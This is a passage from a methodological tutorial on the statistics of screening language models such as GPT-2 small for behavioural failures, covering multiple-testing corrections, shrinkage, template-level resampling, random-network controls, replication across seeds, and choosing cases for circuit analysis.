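### Checking that a rewrite keeps the meaning

Rewording a prompt helps locate the change only if the correct answer stays the same. Liu and Chu had GPT-5.4 write their paraphrases and retried any that failed a word-count check, which catches malformed paraphrases but not changes in meaning.

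Rewording a prompt can change the correct next word even when the meaning stays the same. "John gave a bottle of milk to" and "Mary was given a bottle of milk by" describe the same event, but the first should end in "Mary" and the second in "John". "John was given a bottle of milk by" should also end in "Mary", but it describes a different event, in which Mary is the giver. For a next-token task, the check therefore has to cover both the event and the word that completes the sentence.

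1. Write each rewrite as a second template with the same slots, and state who gives, who receives and which slot holds the answer. The program can then work out the right answer for every prompt.
2. Show the two versions to different people who didn't write them, and ask them to complete the sentence and say who gave what to whom. *BLiMP* required a majority of its judges to agree with the label on at least four of the five pairs sampled from each group, which is a reasonable minimum.
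3. Compare the model's average loss on the two versions, as when checking templates for unnatural sentences.
4. Apply the rewrite to both halves of a contrast pair, and recalculate the preference and the response.

The last step also shows what kind of sensitivity a flip represents. Suppose a rewrite of the milk pair raises the preference for "John" from 0.769 to 4 and leaves the response at 3.507. The model now answers "John" in both halves, but changing the giver still shifts its output as much as before. If the preference instead stays at 0.769 and the response drops to 0.5, the model also answers "John" in both halves, because it now barely uses the information about who gave the milk.

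## Telling a real difference between categories from chance

Researchers usually pick categories for close study by their screening scores, starting with the worst. The worst score depends partly on which sentences happened to be sampled. GPT-2 small always produces the same margin for the same sentence, but most screens cover only some of the sentences in which a name could appear, and some names get harder sentences than others.

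### Testing many categories at once

Suppose a screen covers 200 names and the model handles all of them equally well. Testing each name at the 5% significance level will still flag about 10 of them by chance. A researcher who reports only those names, each with a p-value below 0.05, will make chance differences look real.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. With 200 tests, a name counts as different only if its p-value is below 0.00025. This keeps the chance of any false hit under 5%, but names that do differ can easily miss such a strict threshold.

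Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected share of hits that are false. One intended use was screening chemicals for new drugs, where researchers want many candidates but too many false leads would burden the next stage. A behavioural screen is similar, since every flagged name means more prompt editing and patching. Their procedure has five steps.

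1. Compute a p-value for each category, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the category didn't really differ.
2. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable false discovery rate *q*, such as 0.05, and give the p-value at rank *i* the threshold *i* × *q* / *m*.
4. Find the largest rank at which the p-value is at or below its threshold.
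5. Flag that category and every category with a smaller p-value.

Benjamini and Hochberg apply it to 15 comparisons from a trial of two heart attack treatments.

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | flagged |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0067 | flagged |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0100 | flagged |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0133 | flagged |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0167 | not flagged |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0200 | not flagged |
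| 7 | 0.0298 | 0.0233 | not flagged |
| 8 | 0.0344 | 0.0267 | not flagged |
| 9 | 0.0459 | 0.0300 | not flagged |
| 10–15 | 0.3240 or more | 0.0333–0.0500 | not flagged |

Nine of the p-values are below 0.05. The procedure flags four of them, and Bonferroni flags three. The procedure can also flag a p-value that is above its own threshold if a larger p-value is below its threshold. For example, if the third and fourth values had been 0.011 and 0.013, the procedure would flag the third even though it is above 0.0100, because the fourth is below 0.0133.

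The 5% is an average over many screens, so any one list may contain a larger share of false hits. The original proof also assumes independent tests, which is doubtful when every name appears in the same few templates.

### How much of the gap will remain

A small p-value suggests that a category differs, but it doesn't measure the size of the difference. *On Estimating Many Means, Selection Bias, and the Bootstrap* (2013) explains why the largest and smallest sample means tend to exaggerate it. The category with the largest sample mean probably has a large true mean, but chance probably raised its sample mean too, just as chance probably lowered the smallest one. On fresh data, both tend to move back towards the average, which is known as regression to the mean.

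A test set might have 100 categories of 40 prompts each, with the model's true accuracy averaging 70% across categories and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The sampling error of one category's score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 40), or about 7.2 points, so chance contributes more to the spread than the true differences do. The observed scores therefore have a standard deviation of √(5² + 7.2²), or about 8.8 points. The lowest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest observed score should be about 48%.

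To estimate its true accuracy, the researcher shrinks its gap from the mean:

estimate = mean + (observed − mean) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies and σ is the sampling error. The shrinkage factor is 25 / 77.5, or 0.32, so about a third of the 22-point gap should remain on fresh prompts.

| | 40 prompts each | 400 prompts each |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | 7.2 points | 2.3 points |
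| Standard deviation of observed scores | 8.8 points | 5.5 points |
| Expected score of the worst category | 48% | 56% |
| Shrinkage factor | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| Expected score on fresh prompts | 63% | 59% |

When each category is screened with 400 prompts instead of 40, the worst category looks less extreme in the screen. But the model should do worse on fresh prompts from that category than from the one picked with 40 prompts, because the larger sample is more likely to identify a category that really is difficult.

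The formula applies Bayes' rule to a two-stage model like the one in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*. The true values come from one distribution, and each observation scatters around its true value. The example assumes that both distributions are normal and that the prompts are independent. In practice, researchers don't know τ, so they estimate τ² by subtracting the squared sampling error from the variance of the observed scores. With 100 categories, this estimate is imprecise. In the example, it would be 25 with a standard error of about 11, so any shrinkage factor between 0.2 and 0.4 would be plausible.

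The normal assumption can fail for the categories a screen is meant to find. If the model handles 99 names about equally well but gets one right only 30% of the time, the formula would raise the estimate for that name to 57%, even though the low score is real. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examines a more flexible correction based on the shape of the observed distribution, but a single name far from the rest leaves little data to estimate that shape. It is simpler to look at a histogram and test the name on fresh prompts.

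The raw ranking is still useful for choosing what to study. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) analyses experiments that pick the best of several treatments. In its simulations, the uncorrected ranking was the best way to choose a treatment, but the estimate of the winner's performance needed correcting when the treatments were similar. The same distinction between choosing and estimating applies to picking the worst category. In the 40-prompt example, the chosen category scores 48% but has a true accuracy of about 63%, so the score is about 15 points too low. The choice itself is less far off, because the category's true accuracy is only a few points above that of the truly worst category, which is about 57%.

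The ranking is misleading if categories differ in size, because small categories tend to end up at both extremes. In the same example, a category that scored 45% on 10 prompts would have an estimated true accuracy of 67%, while one that scored 55% on 400 prompts would have an estimate of 58%. The larger category is the better candidate despite its higher score, because its estimated true accuracy is lower.

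Averaging several of the worst categories doesn't remove the bias either. *Regressive research*, which discusses psychology experiments that sort participants into groups after testing them, explains that errors within a selected group don't cancel out. This is because the selection has favoured errors in one direction. The ten worst categories in the 40-prompt example would average about 55% in the screen and about 65% on fresh prompts.

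Selecting by p-value also exaggerates differences. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) points out that significant results overestimate effect sizes, especially when the effect is small compared with its standard error. If the true gap equals one standard error, a 5% test will detect it about 17% of the time, and the estimates in those cases will average about 2.5 times the true gap.

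### Strings, templates and names as units

These calculations treat the prompts as independent observations. Many corrections for selection bias also assume that the estimates for different categories are independent, which Tan (2014) considers unrealistic. In a templated screen, sentences from one template share nearly all their words, and every name appears in the same templates.

Suppose a researcher tests a name on 300 prompts, 20 from each of 15 templates. The name's average margin varies between templates with a standard deviation of 1, and the margins within each template also have a standard deviation of 1. Treating all 300 prompts as independent gives a standard error of √(2/300), or 0.08. The correct standard error for a claim about templates in general is √(1/15 + 1/300), or 0.265. The 300 prompts give the same precision as about 29 independent ones, and using ten times as many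 from the same templates would lower the standard error only to 0.259.

Running every string that the word lists and templates can produce, as in the full crossing that revealed the Lisa and Katie failure, removes sampling error for those lists and templates. That pair's mean margin is exact for the strings tested, but it doesn't show what would happen in a sixteenth template. What counts as an independent unit therefore depends on the claim.

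| Claim about GPT-2 small | Unit to resample |
|---|---|
| It does badly on these exact strings | None, if the screen ran all of them |
| It does badly on Lisa and Katie in sentences of this kind | Templates |
| It does badly when Lisa is the giver, whoever receives | Receivers and templates |
| It does worse on pairs of women's names | Names and templates |

A bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole templates.

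1. Compute the name's mean margin in each template.
2. Draw 15 templates at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and average their means.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

The name in the earlier example averages 1.8 because its margin is 3 in twelve templates and −3 in the other three. With 20 prompts per template, resampling individual prompts gives a range of about 1.5 to 2.1, while resampling whole templates gives 0.6 to 3.0. If other names average 2.5, this name looks clearly worse when prompts are resampled, but not when templates are. Near-duplicate templates should be resampled together, which leaves about nine units for IOI instead of 15.

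To test a claim about women's names, the researcher draws names with replacement from the women's and men's lists and keeps the prompts in which both the giver and the receiver were drawn. Resampling pairs instead would treat "Lisa and Katie" and "Lisa and Michelle" as independent, although they share a name. Drawing both names and templates in each repetition accounts for the variation from each. The resulting range is usually slightly too wide, which is safer than being too narrow.

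The number of templates also limits how strong the evidence can be. If a name is no different from the others and is equally likely to score above or below them in each template, the probability that it falls on the same side in all 15 is 2/2¹⁵, or 0.00006. With nine templates the probability is 0.004. With four it is 0.125, so a screen with only four templates can't reach the 5% level on this test, however many places and objects it uses.

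A shuffling test can account for shared templates and multiple comparisons at once.

1. Make a table with a row for each name and a column for each template, and put the mean margin in each cell.
2. Average each row and record the lowest average.
3. Shuffle the values within each column, which removes any consistent difference between names, and record the lowest row average again.
4. Repeat the shuffle *B* times and calculate p = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1), where *k* is the number of shuffles with a lowest average at or below the original one.

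The test compares the worst-scoring name with the worst score that chance would produce. Within each template, every name must appear with the same mixture of places, objects and partner names. Otherwise, a name could score badly because of the words around it.

### Randomly initialised networks

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found spots in the brain that appeared to predict emotional situations, because it did not correct for the number of spots tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem, and tests this by analysing networks that have learned nothing.

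One demonstration uses BERT, an older Google language model, with random weights. The paper took the model's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews and checked whether their main components at each layer correlated with positive or negative sentiment. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, but they were weak, and a Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction should remove them.

Probing classifiers are a harder case because they can perform far better than chance on random networks. Even random layers pass on information about the words in a sentence, and a classifier can use it. The paper therefore compares trained models with 100 randomised copies.

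- For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies.
- For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random copies. The other layers still carry the information, but much of it is already present in the token embeddings.
- For the coordinates of place names in Pythia-160M, the random copies kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and this fell to about 38% after random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than that.

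Correcting for multiple tests removes accidental correlations, but you can't tell from it whether a strong result comes from training. That requires a comparison with random networks.

The same control takes little compute in a behavioural screen. GPT-2 small with random weights would also give different logits to different names, and the differences might persist across templates and pass any correction for multiple tests. In a contrast pair, they should appear mostly as a fixed preference for one name, while the response to a change of giver stays close to zero. Comparing the trained model's response with those of 20 random networks can give a p-value as low as 1/21, or 0.048. A researcher testing many names needs more networks.

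Randomising only some layers tests what those layers contribute, and testing a partly trained checkpoint shows what the model had learned by that point. A published claim about a particular name needs such tests, but a first pass through a list of names doesn't, since *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't call for them in exploratory work.

A deeper problem, according to the paper, is that several explanations can fit the same behaviour. If either of two components is enough to produce the output, a circuit with one or both of them reproduces it perfectly. Switching the components on separately can distinguish between these circuits, but testing more prompts can't. The backup heads in IOI create a similar ambiguity.

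### Replicating a difference

A researcher can test whether a difference holds up by changing one thing at a time, in this order.

1. **New fillers.** Keep the name and templates but use new places and objects. If the gap disappears, it was probably due to chance or to particular words, as with "the keys". For a claim about a group of names, use new names too.
2. **New templates.** If the gap disappears here, it depends on the original sentence structures.
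3. **Another training seed or checkpoint.** If it disappears here, it may be specific to one training run, or to one point within that run.
4. **Another model.** If it disappears here, it may depend on the architecture, training data, size or tokenizer.

A replication needs to be large enough to detect the gap that remains after shrinkage. If the worst category's true accuracy is 63% and the average is 70%, a test on 40 fresh prompts has about a 15% chance of reaching significance. About 360 independent prompts would raise that to 80%. A null result from a small replication is therefore weak evidence against the difference.

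*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides ten training runs of the Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The runs use different seeds, so they differ in their starting weights and in the order and grouping of the training text. Each has 154 saved checkpoints. Overall accuracy was mostly consistent between seeds, but agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only moderate, with a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On four-option questions with evenly spread answers, a κ of 0.5 means two models choose the same option about 62% of the time.

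Two seeds could therefore have the same IOI accuracy and fail on different names. It is unclear whether they do, because these benchmarks are much harder for small models than IOI, and seeds may agree more on easier prompts. One extra seed could also be unrepresentative, since two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in training loss and unusual final accuracy. If a failure appears in all ten runs, a researcher can be 95% confident that it would occur in at least 74% of runs trained the same way.

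Agreement between seeds doesn't show that they share a complex mechanism. After about 1,000 training steps, κ was higher, at about 0.7, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models were all choosing the same wrong default answer. Similarly, several seeds might fail on Lisa and Katie because they share a simple preference for one of the names. Checkpoints from the same run are even weaker independent evidence, because the model's answers increasingly match its final ones as training continues. They are more useful for checking whether a failure is temporary.

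GPT-2 small's published weights come from a single run, but van der Wal and colleagues point to an earlier set of ten GPT-2 training runs, at 124 and 355 million parameters. The 124-million-parameter runs would be the closest test of whether the name failures depend on the seed. If they do, the failures are still worth explaining, but the explanation would apply to the published GPT-2 small, not to its architecture in general. A gap that disappears with new objects is a poor target for internal analysis, because there may be no weakness specific to the name.

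## Choosing the cases for internal analysis

A difference that holds up on new words and templates covers more prompts than anyone can examine internally. The full crossing of names has over 900 sentences in which Lisa gives something to Katie, and a single contrast pair took 204 patched runs. A researcher can study at most a few hundred prompts, and the kinds they pick limit what they can conclude.

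### What each kind of case can show

| Kind of case | Example | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical success | A random IOI sentence with a margin near 3.6 | How the model usually gets the right name | Why it sometimes fails |
| Clear failure | Lisa gives to Katie, margin below −1 | Which components raise the wrong name | Whether they do the same when the model is right |
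| Case near the boundary | Lisa gives to Katie, margin within 0.5 of zero | Which small changes tip the answer | Which components matter most |
| Matched stable control | The same sentence with another receiver, answered correctly | That the failure depends on the receiver's name | Which property of the name matters |

A single pair of names can provide several of these. If the margins for Lisa and Katie are normally distributed with the published mean and spread, about a fifth of the sentences have margins below −1, a fifth have margins above 1, and a third have margins within 0.5 of zero.

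Clear failures are easy to misread when studied alone. In ordinary IOI sentences, one head in layer 10 and one in layer 11 reduce the margin, but the model still answers correctly. Finding that the same heads reduce the margin in a failure explains little unless they reduce it more than in a matched success.

With cases near the boundary, almost any intervention changes the answer, so a researcher should compare changes in the margin instead of counting flips.

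Moghadasi and Ghaderi show what can happen when the controls don't match. They compared GPT-2 small's activations on 61 failed and 239 successful IOI prompts, using a sparse autoencoder that splits the residual stream entering layer 8 into 24,576 features. After a strict correction for multiple tests, 146 features differed between the groups. The strongest of these was on average 56 times as active on the failures as on the successes, and an online catalogue labels it as relating to cryptographic keys.

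But most of the failures came from the prompts with "the keys", so anything in the model that responds to that word would separate the groups. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the feature's contribution, accuracy on the "keys" prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4% instead of rising. When they generated new prompts with four other random seeds, a different feature ranked first each time. Among the prompts with other objects, only five features passed the same correction, although those prompts had 19 failures, so there was also less data for detecting such features.

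A better control would be the same sentence with "the ball" in place of "the keys", because any internal difference would then have to come from the object.

### Does the model have to do the task well?

Researchers usually require a model to do a task well before they look for its mechanism, and Mueller and colleagues add that it should also do well on the contrast prompts. For GPT-2 small, these requirements exclude every task in their benchmark except indirect object identification (IOI). The model scores 9% on subtraction, 6% on multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, 3% on school science questions and 0% on addition.

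Some of these scores reflect the answer format more than the task. Guessing would score 25% on four-option questions, so 6% and 3% probably mean that the model rarely replies with an option letter. On IOI, Llama-3.1 8B scores only 69%, while the much smaller Qwen-2.5 0.5B scores 99%. These scores come from freely generated text, and the larger model is unlikely to be worse at telling who receives the drink. The margin is also worth checking before excluding a task.

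The rule is also usually applied to a whole task. IOI passes, but the Lisa and Katie sentences would fail on their own, since the model gets about half of them wrong. In a study of failures, it makes more sense to require good performance on the neighbouring cases. If the model handles Lisa with most other receivers, there is a working mechanism to compare with the failure, which there would not be if it were at chance on every name.

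The contrast prompts need the same check, because they partly define the task. Mueller and colleagues give the example of an IOI contrast that replaces a name with a random one. The task then becomes choosing the right receiver over a random name, rather than just producing the right receiver. For Lisa and Katie, swapping the two roles tests how the model uses the giver's identity, while replacing Katie with another receiver tests what is special about Katie.

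The circuit-model distance suits the study of failures better than the circuit performance ratio. Both metrics use a curve of a circuit's faithfulness against the share of the model's connections that it keeps. The circuit performance ratio is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, the faithfulness of a circuit that matches the full model, so 0 is best.

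Suppose the full model has a margin of 0.02 on a Lisa and Katie sentence, and a margin of −1.8 with every component disabled. A circuit with a margin of 2.0 then has a faithfulness of 3.8 / 1.82, or about 2.1. This circuit gets a better score on the first metric because it does better than the model, but a worse score on the second. A researcher studying the failure needs the second metric, since a circuit that gets the answer right hasn't reproduced the failure.

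### Crossing the two names

The low margin for Lisa and Katie could come from Lisa as the giver, from Katie as the receiver, or from the combination. A crossed design separates these by testing Lisa and other givers with Katie and other receivers, which makes four cells. If *m* is the mean margin in a cell, with the giver named first, the difference of differences is

D = [m(Lisa, Katie) − m(Lisa, other)] − [m(other, Katie) − m(other, other)]

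With ronakrm's published means, the first bracket is 0.018 − 1.817, or about −1.8. The post doesn't give the means for the other two cells. The table uses an assumed margin of 3.5 when neither name is involved and shows three possible results for Katie.

| Katie's mean margin with other givers (invented) | Second bracket | D | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0 | −1.8 | Katie is difficult only when Lisa gives |
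| 2.6 | −0.9 | −0.9 | Half of the drop occurs with any giver, half only with Lisa |
| 1.7 | −1.8 | 0 | Katie is equally difficult with every giver |

In these figures, Lisa also lowers the margin by about 1.7 with other receivers. In the last row, the losses from the two names add up to the whole drop from 3.5 to about zero, so the pair needs no separate explanation. A fixed preference for some names over others would produce this pattern, so a D clearly different from zero would show that fixed preferences aren't the full explanation.

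D should be calculated from margins, because accuracy can show an interaction where there is none. In the last row, if the margins in each cell have a standard deviation of 1.2, the error rates are about 0.2% with neither name, 7% with Lisa alone, 8% with Katie alone and 50% with both. The difference of differences in error rates is about 36 percentage points, even though the two names' effects on the margin add exactly.

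Wang and colleagues used a crossed design inside the model to test how the S-inhibition heads steer the name mover heads away from the giver. The S-inhibition heads could signal which name occurred twice or where that name first appeared, so they replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from prompts in which one or both signals were different. The table gives the resulting margins.

| Name signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal | Difference |
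|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 | 4.54 |
| From random names | 2.45 | −1.96 | 4.41 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 | 4.93 |

Inverting the position signal lowers the margin by 4.4 to 4.9, regardless of the name signal. The two effects therefore nearly add, since changing one signal alters the other's effect by about 0.5 at most. Wang and colleagues approximate the margin as 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal. Each signal is 1 when original and −1 when inverted, and a random name counts as 0. The average error is 7% of the normal margin.

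For Lisa and Katie, the design could work as follows.

1. Write new templates, because the original ones helped to single out this pair as the worst.
2. Draw ten other givers and ten other receivers at random from the women's names. All four cells then contain pairs of women, so a general difficulty with two women's names can't explain D.
3. In each template, use the same place, object and name order in all four cells.
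4. Calculate D separately for each template, average the results, and resample whole templates to estimate the uncertainty.
5. Repeat with men's names as the comparison, to see whether gender matters.

### Drawing the sentences

Screening all four cells takes little compute, but only some of the sentences can go on to patching. With 15 templates, two name orders and two random choices of place and object, each cell has 60 sentences and the probe set has 240. A random draw from the 60 Lisa and Katie sentences should include about 12 clear failures, 12 clear successes and 20 cases near the boundary.

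The most extreme failures are unrepresentative, although their effects are easier to see. The 20 lowest of 900 Lisa and Katie sentences would have an average margin of about −2.8, compared with 0.018 for the whole group, and some would be that low because of an awkward object or template. A circuit found on them might explain why the model sometimes scores "Lisa" much higher, but the usual problem with this pair is that the model barely distinguishes the names.

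If a random sample contains too few clear failures, a researcher can randomly draw more from all the sentences below a cut-off chosen in advance. Results from these extra sentences apply to clear failures, not to the pair in general.

### From a screen to patching: *Fragile Reasoning*

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) began with a behavioural screen and went on to patching and attempted repairs. They took 677 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level arithmetic word problems. They changed the characters' names in 341 and the number format in the other 336, for instance from "$5" to "5 dollars". Three instruction-tuned models, all far larger than GPT-2 small, answered both versions. A pair counted as a flip only if the model got the original right and the reworded version wrong.

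For each model, the researchers used the first 60 flips for patching. They ran the model on the reworded problem and, one layer at a time, substituted hidden states from the original run at the positions where the two versions diverged. In a separate test, they zeroed the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time.

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips, all pairs | 45.1% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
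| Flips, new names | 27.3% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| Flips, new number format | 63.1% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| Right answer restored by patching | 3/60 | 43/60 | 0/60 |
| Restored by zeroing an MLP layer | 21/60 | 46/60 | 29/60 |
| Flips fixed by the best repair | 5.2% | 12.2% | 7.2% |

Han and colleagues conclude that the models fail in different ways. They call Llama's failures "localized" because patching restores the answer in more than half of them. They call Mistral's failures "distributed" and Qwen's "entangled" because patching restores the answer in fewer than 10% of the failures for each model. These two differ in whether zeroing attention layers or MLP layers restores more answers.

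If the 60 cases were random, the gap between Llama's and Mistral's recovery rates under patching is too large for sampling error to explain. The 95% interval is roughly 59% to 82% for Llama and 2% to 14% for Mistral. But a low recovery rate doesn't necessarily mean the failure is spread through the model.

If two prompts have the same number of tokens and differ only in a name, restoring the changed positions in an early layer makes the run almost identical to the original, as it did in the milk pair, so it should nearly always restore the answer. The lack of any recoveries in 60 attempts therefore suggests that the patch may not have worked as intended in Qwen. It may have copied activations from the wrong word, because changing "$5" to "5 dollars" moves the number and two names can have different numbers of tokens. Models also tokenise text differently, which could explain some of the contrast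 between them. Running the patch first on name swaps with equal token counts would be a useful check, because early-layer recovery there should be close to 100%.

The other results also fit the three labels poorly. In Qwen, zeroing a single MLP layer restored 29 of 60 answers and zeroing a single attention layer restored 24, so changing one layer reversed many of the "entangled" failures. In Mistral, the figures were 21 and 27. The distinction between "entangled" and "distributed" therefore depends on differences of five or six cases in 60, which could easily be chance.

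The patching and zeroing also included no stable controls, which are problems that a model got right both times or wrong both times, so it is unclear how many of these recoveries happened by chance. With 28 or 32 layers to try, some disturbances may happen to produce the right answer. Zeroing the same layers in the stable problems would show how often this breaks a correct answer and how often it corrects a wrong one by accident.

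Taking the first 60 flips could also have affected the results. Judging by the percentages, Mistral had about 93 name flips, Llama 80 and Qwen 62. If the file lists the name pairs first, all 60 cases in every model would be name swaps, and the more disruptive number changes would be missing. If it lists the number changes first, the name swaps would be missing. A random 60 would contain about 40 number changes in each model. Drawing 30 of each type at random would allow a separate result for each type. The models may also have flipped on different problems, so a comparison between them should include some problems on which all three flipped.

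Han and colleagues report how many answers changed from right to wrong but not how many changed from wrong to right, so it is hard to tell whether rewording makes the problems harder or mainly changes the results on problems that a model could get either way. For 63.1% of the number pairs to flip from right to wrong, Mistral must have got at least 63.1% of the originals right and at most 36.9% of the reworded versions. That is a surprisingly large effect for a change of format, so it is worth checking whether the scoring program treats "$18" and "18 dollars" as the same answer.

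Han and colleagues also looked for signs of failure across all 677 pairs. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to an earlier layer's hidden state to see what the model would predict from that layer. In all three models, the top predictions for the two versions diverged earlier on average in pairs that flipped than in pairs that didn't. In Mistral, the average was layer 9.1 for flips and 11.6 for other pairs. A second measure, the Cascading Amplification Index, is the share of layers after the first divergence at which the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two runs increases. It averaged 0.616 for Mistral's flips and 0.545 for its other pairs.

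These differences are statistically significant but predict individual flips only modestly. The index has an AUC of 0.679 for Mistral, 0.593 for Llama and 0.560 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance. Even in Mistral, a random flipped pair has a higher index than a random unflipped pair only about 68% of the time. Computing the index also requires running both versions through to the last layer, and by then the researcher could check for a flip by reading the answers. The unflipped pairs include problems that the model got wrong both times, so the comparison isn't purely between failures and stable successes.

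The repairs are the paper's main test of the three labels. The best method for every model was to add the average difference between original and reworded hidden states during the run, which fixed 27 of 222 flips in Llama, 14 of 195 in Qwen and 16 of 305 in Mistral. Retraining a few layers of Qwen did equally well, but directly editing the weights of its MLP layers made things worse, and most of the resulting outputs were malformed.

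Llama's failures were the easiest to repair, as Han and colleagues expected. Its lead over Mistral is statistically clear, but its lead over Qwen could be chance. There was only one model of each type, so Llama would come first one time in three by luck. Patching restored 72% of Llama's sampled failures, while the best repair fixed 12%, so knowing where a patch works was of limited help in repairing the model.

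### Prompts on which rival explanations disagree

A researcher who already has two explanations can write prompts on which they predict different outputs. For Lisa and Katie, the model may have a fixed preference for "Lisa", or it may barely detect which name occurred twice. The prompt "Katie and Lisa went to the store. Alice gave a drink to" repeats neither name. "Lisa" should still score well above "Katie" if the model has a fixed preference, but the two should score about the same, averaged over both name orders, if the problem is detecting the repetition.

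The distractor test by Wang and colleagues works similarly. They describe the IOI circuit as listing the names, removing any that occur twice and outputting the one that remains. If that is right, repeating the receiver's name should cause errors, whereas a model that tracked who was giving to whom should be unaffected. Adding a sentence about the receiver, such as "Mary had a good day", raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding one about the giver didn't raise it.

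The result supports a role for repetition, but the three-step procedure doesn't fully explain it. When both names are repeated, the procedure leaves no name to choose, yet the model still preferred the right one more than three-quarters of the time. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis of ordinary IOI prompts doesn't cover. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

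A forum post, *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm isn't*, tests repetition more narrowly. It compares sentences such as "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to" with the same sentences with "Cedar Park" in place of "Mary Park". Over 128 matched pairs, repeating the receiver's name lowered the margin by only 0.23 on average and accuracy from 95.4% to 94.5%. The heads that detect repeated tokens responded to the second "Mary" about as strongly as they do to a repeated giver's name, so detecting a repetition doesn't seem to be enough to suppress a name.

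The post includes no patching, so it doesn't show what those heads contributed to the output. Its p-value of 0.0024 was calculated as if the 128 pairs were independent, although they share eight templates and 16 pairs of names. The drop is about a tenth of the 2.4 difference between the two versions of the distractor sentence.

The two tests differ in at least two ways. In the distractor sentences, "Mary" is a person and the subject of a separate sentence, while in "Mary Park" it is part of a place name at the end of the first sentence. Two more prompts would complete a crossed design. In "John and Mary went to Mary's house", the repeated name refers to the person but is not the subject, and in "Mary Park was busy", the place is the subject of its own sentence. Each new prompt needs a control of the same length with a neutral word in place of the repeated name. If the margin drops sharply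 in both prompts where "Mary" is a person, what the name refers to probably matters. If it drops in both prompts with an extra sentence, the name's position or grammatical role is more likely the cause.

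## Checking whether the chosen cases share one mechanism

A probe set for Lisa and Katie might contain 60 sentences with the same giver and receiver and a low average margin. GPT-2 small may not process them all in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found two causes of error, one involving the object and the other the receiver's name, that lead to the same wrong output.

Averaging over sentences can hide differences in mechanism. Suppose that connection A lowers the margin by 2 in half of the sentences and has no effect in the rest, while connection B lowers it by 2 only in the sentences where A has no effect. Each connection then lowers the margin by 1 on average. A circuit search that ranks connections by average effect keeps both, and the circuit is faithful on every sentence because it always contains the connection that matters. A researcher might conclude that A and B work together,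 although no sentence uses both. The search can also miss a connection that raises the margin in half of the sentences and lowers it by the same amount in the others, because its average effect is zero.

### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues created such a mixture on purpose. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found one circuit for adding two numbers and another for entity binding, the task of recalling which object is in which box. They then searched for a third circuit using 600 prompts, half from each task. Each circuit kept 5% of the model's connections, and they tested all three on 200 new prompts per task.

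| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The separate circuits fail on each other's task, which suggests that the model handles the two tasks differently. Nothing in the last row shows this. The search for the mixed circuit had mostly merged the two separate circuits into one. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% are in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

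The same thing happened in GPT-2 small when Rai and colleagues mixed IOI with the task of completing a repeated sequence of names. The sequence circuit scored −0.47 on IOI and the IOI circuit scored 0.24 on sequences, but a circuit found using the mixture scored 0.63 on both.

Mixing tasks doesn't always have this effect. With a cruder estimate of each connection's importance, the circuit found from the mixture of addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it was in effect a circuit for addition alone.

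The proportion of each task in the mixture also affects how well the circuit performs on it. In the GPT-2 small mixture, the circuit did 88% as well on IOI as a dedicated IOI circuit when IOI supplied 30% of the prompts, and matched the dedicated circuit at 40%. A mechanism that handles only a few percent of a probe set could therefore be largely missing from the circuit, which is a reason to give a rare failure its own group instead of leaving it in a general IOI dataset.

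### Transfer between variants of one task

A model may use different mechanisms for different prompts within a single task. This is a more likely problem than accidentally mixing tasks as different as addition and entity binding in one probe set, which rarely happens. To study it, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing one property at a time, such as the number of people in an IOI sentence or the position of the object to recall. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others.

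Such a transfer test needs a rule for what counts as failure. If *f(C, D)* is the faithfulness of circuit *C* on prompts *D*, the shortfall when a circuit found on variant *i* is applied to variant *j* is

shortfall = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

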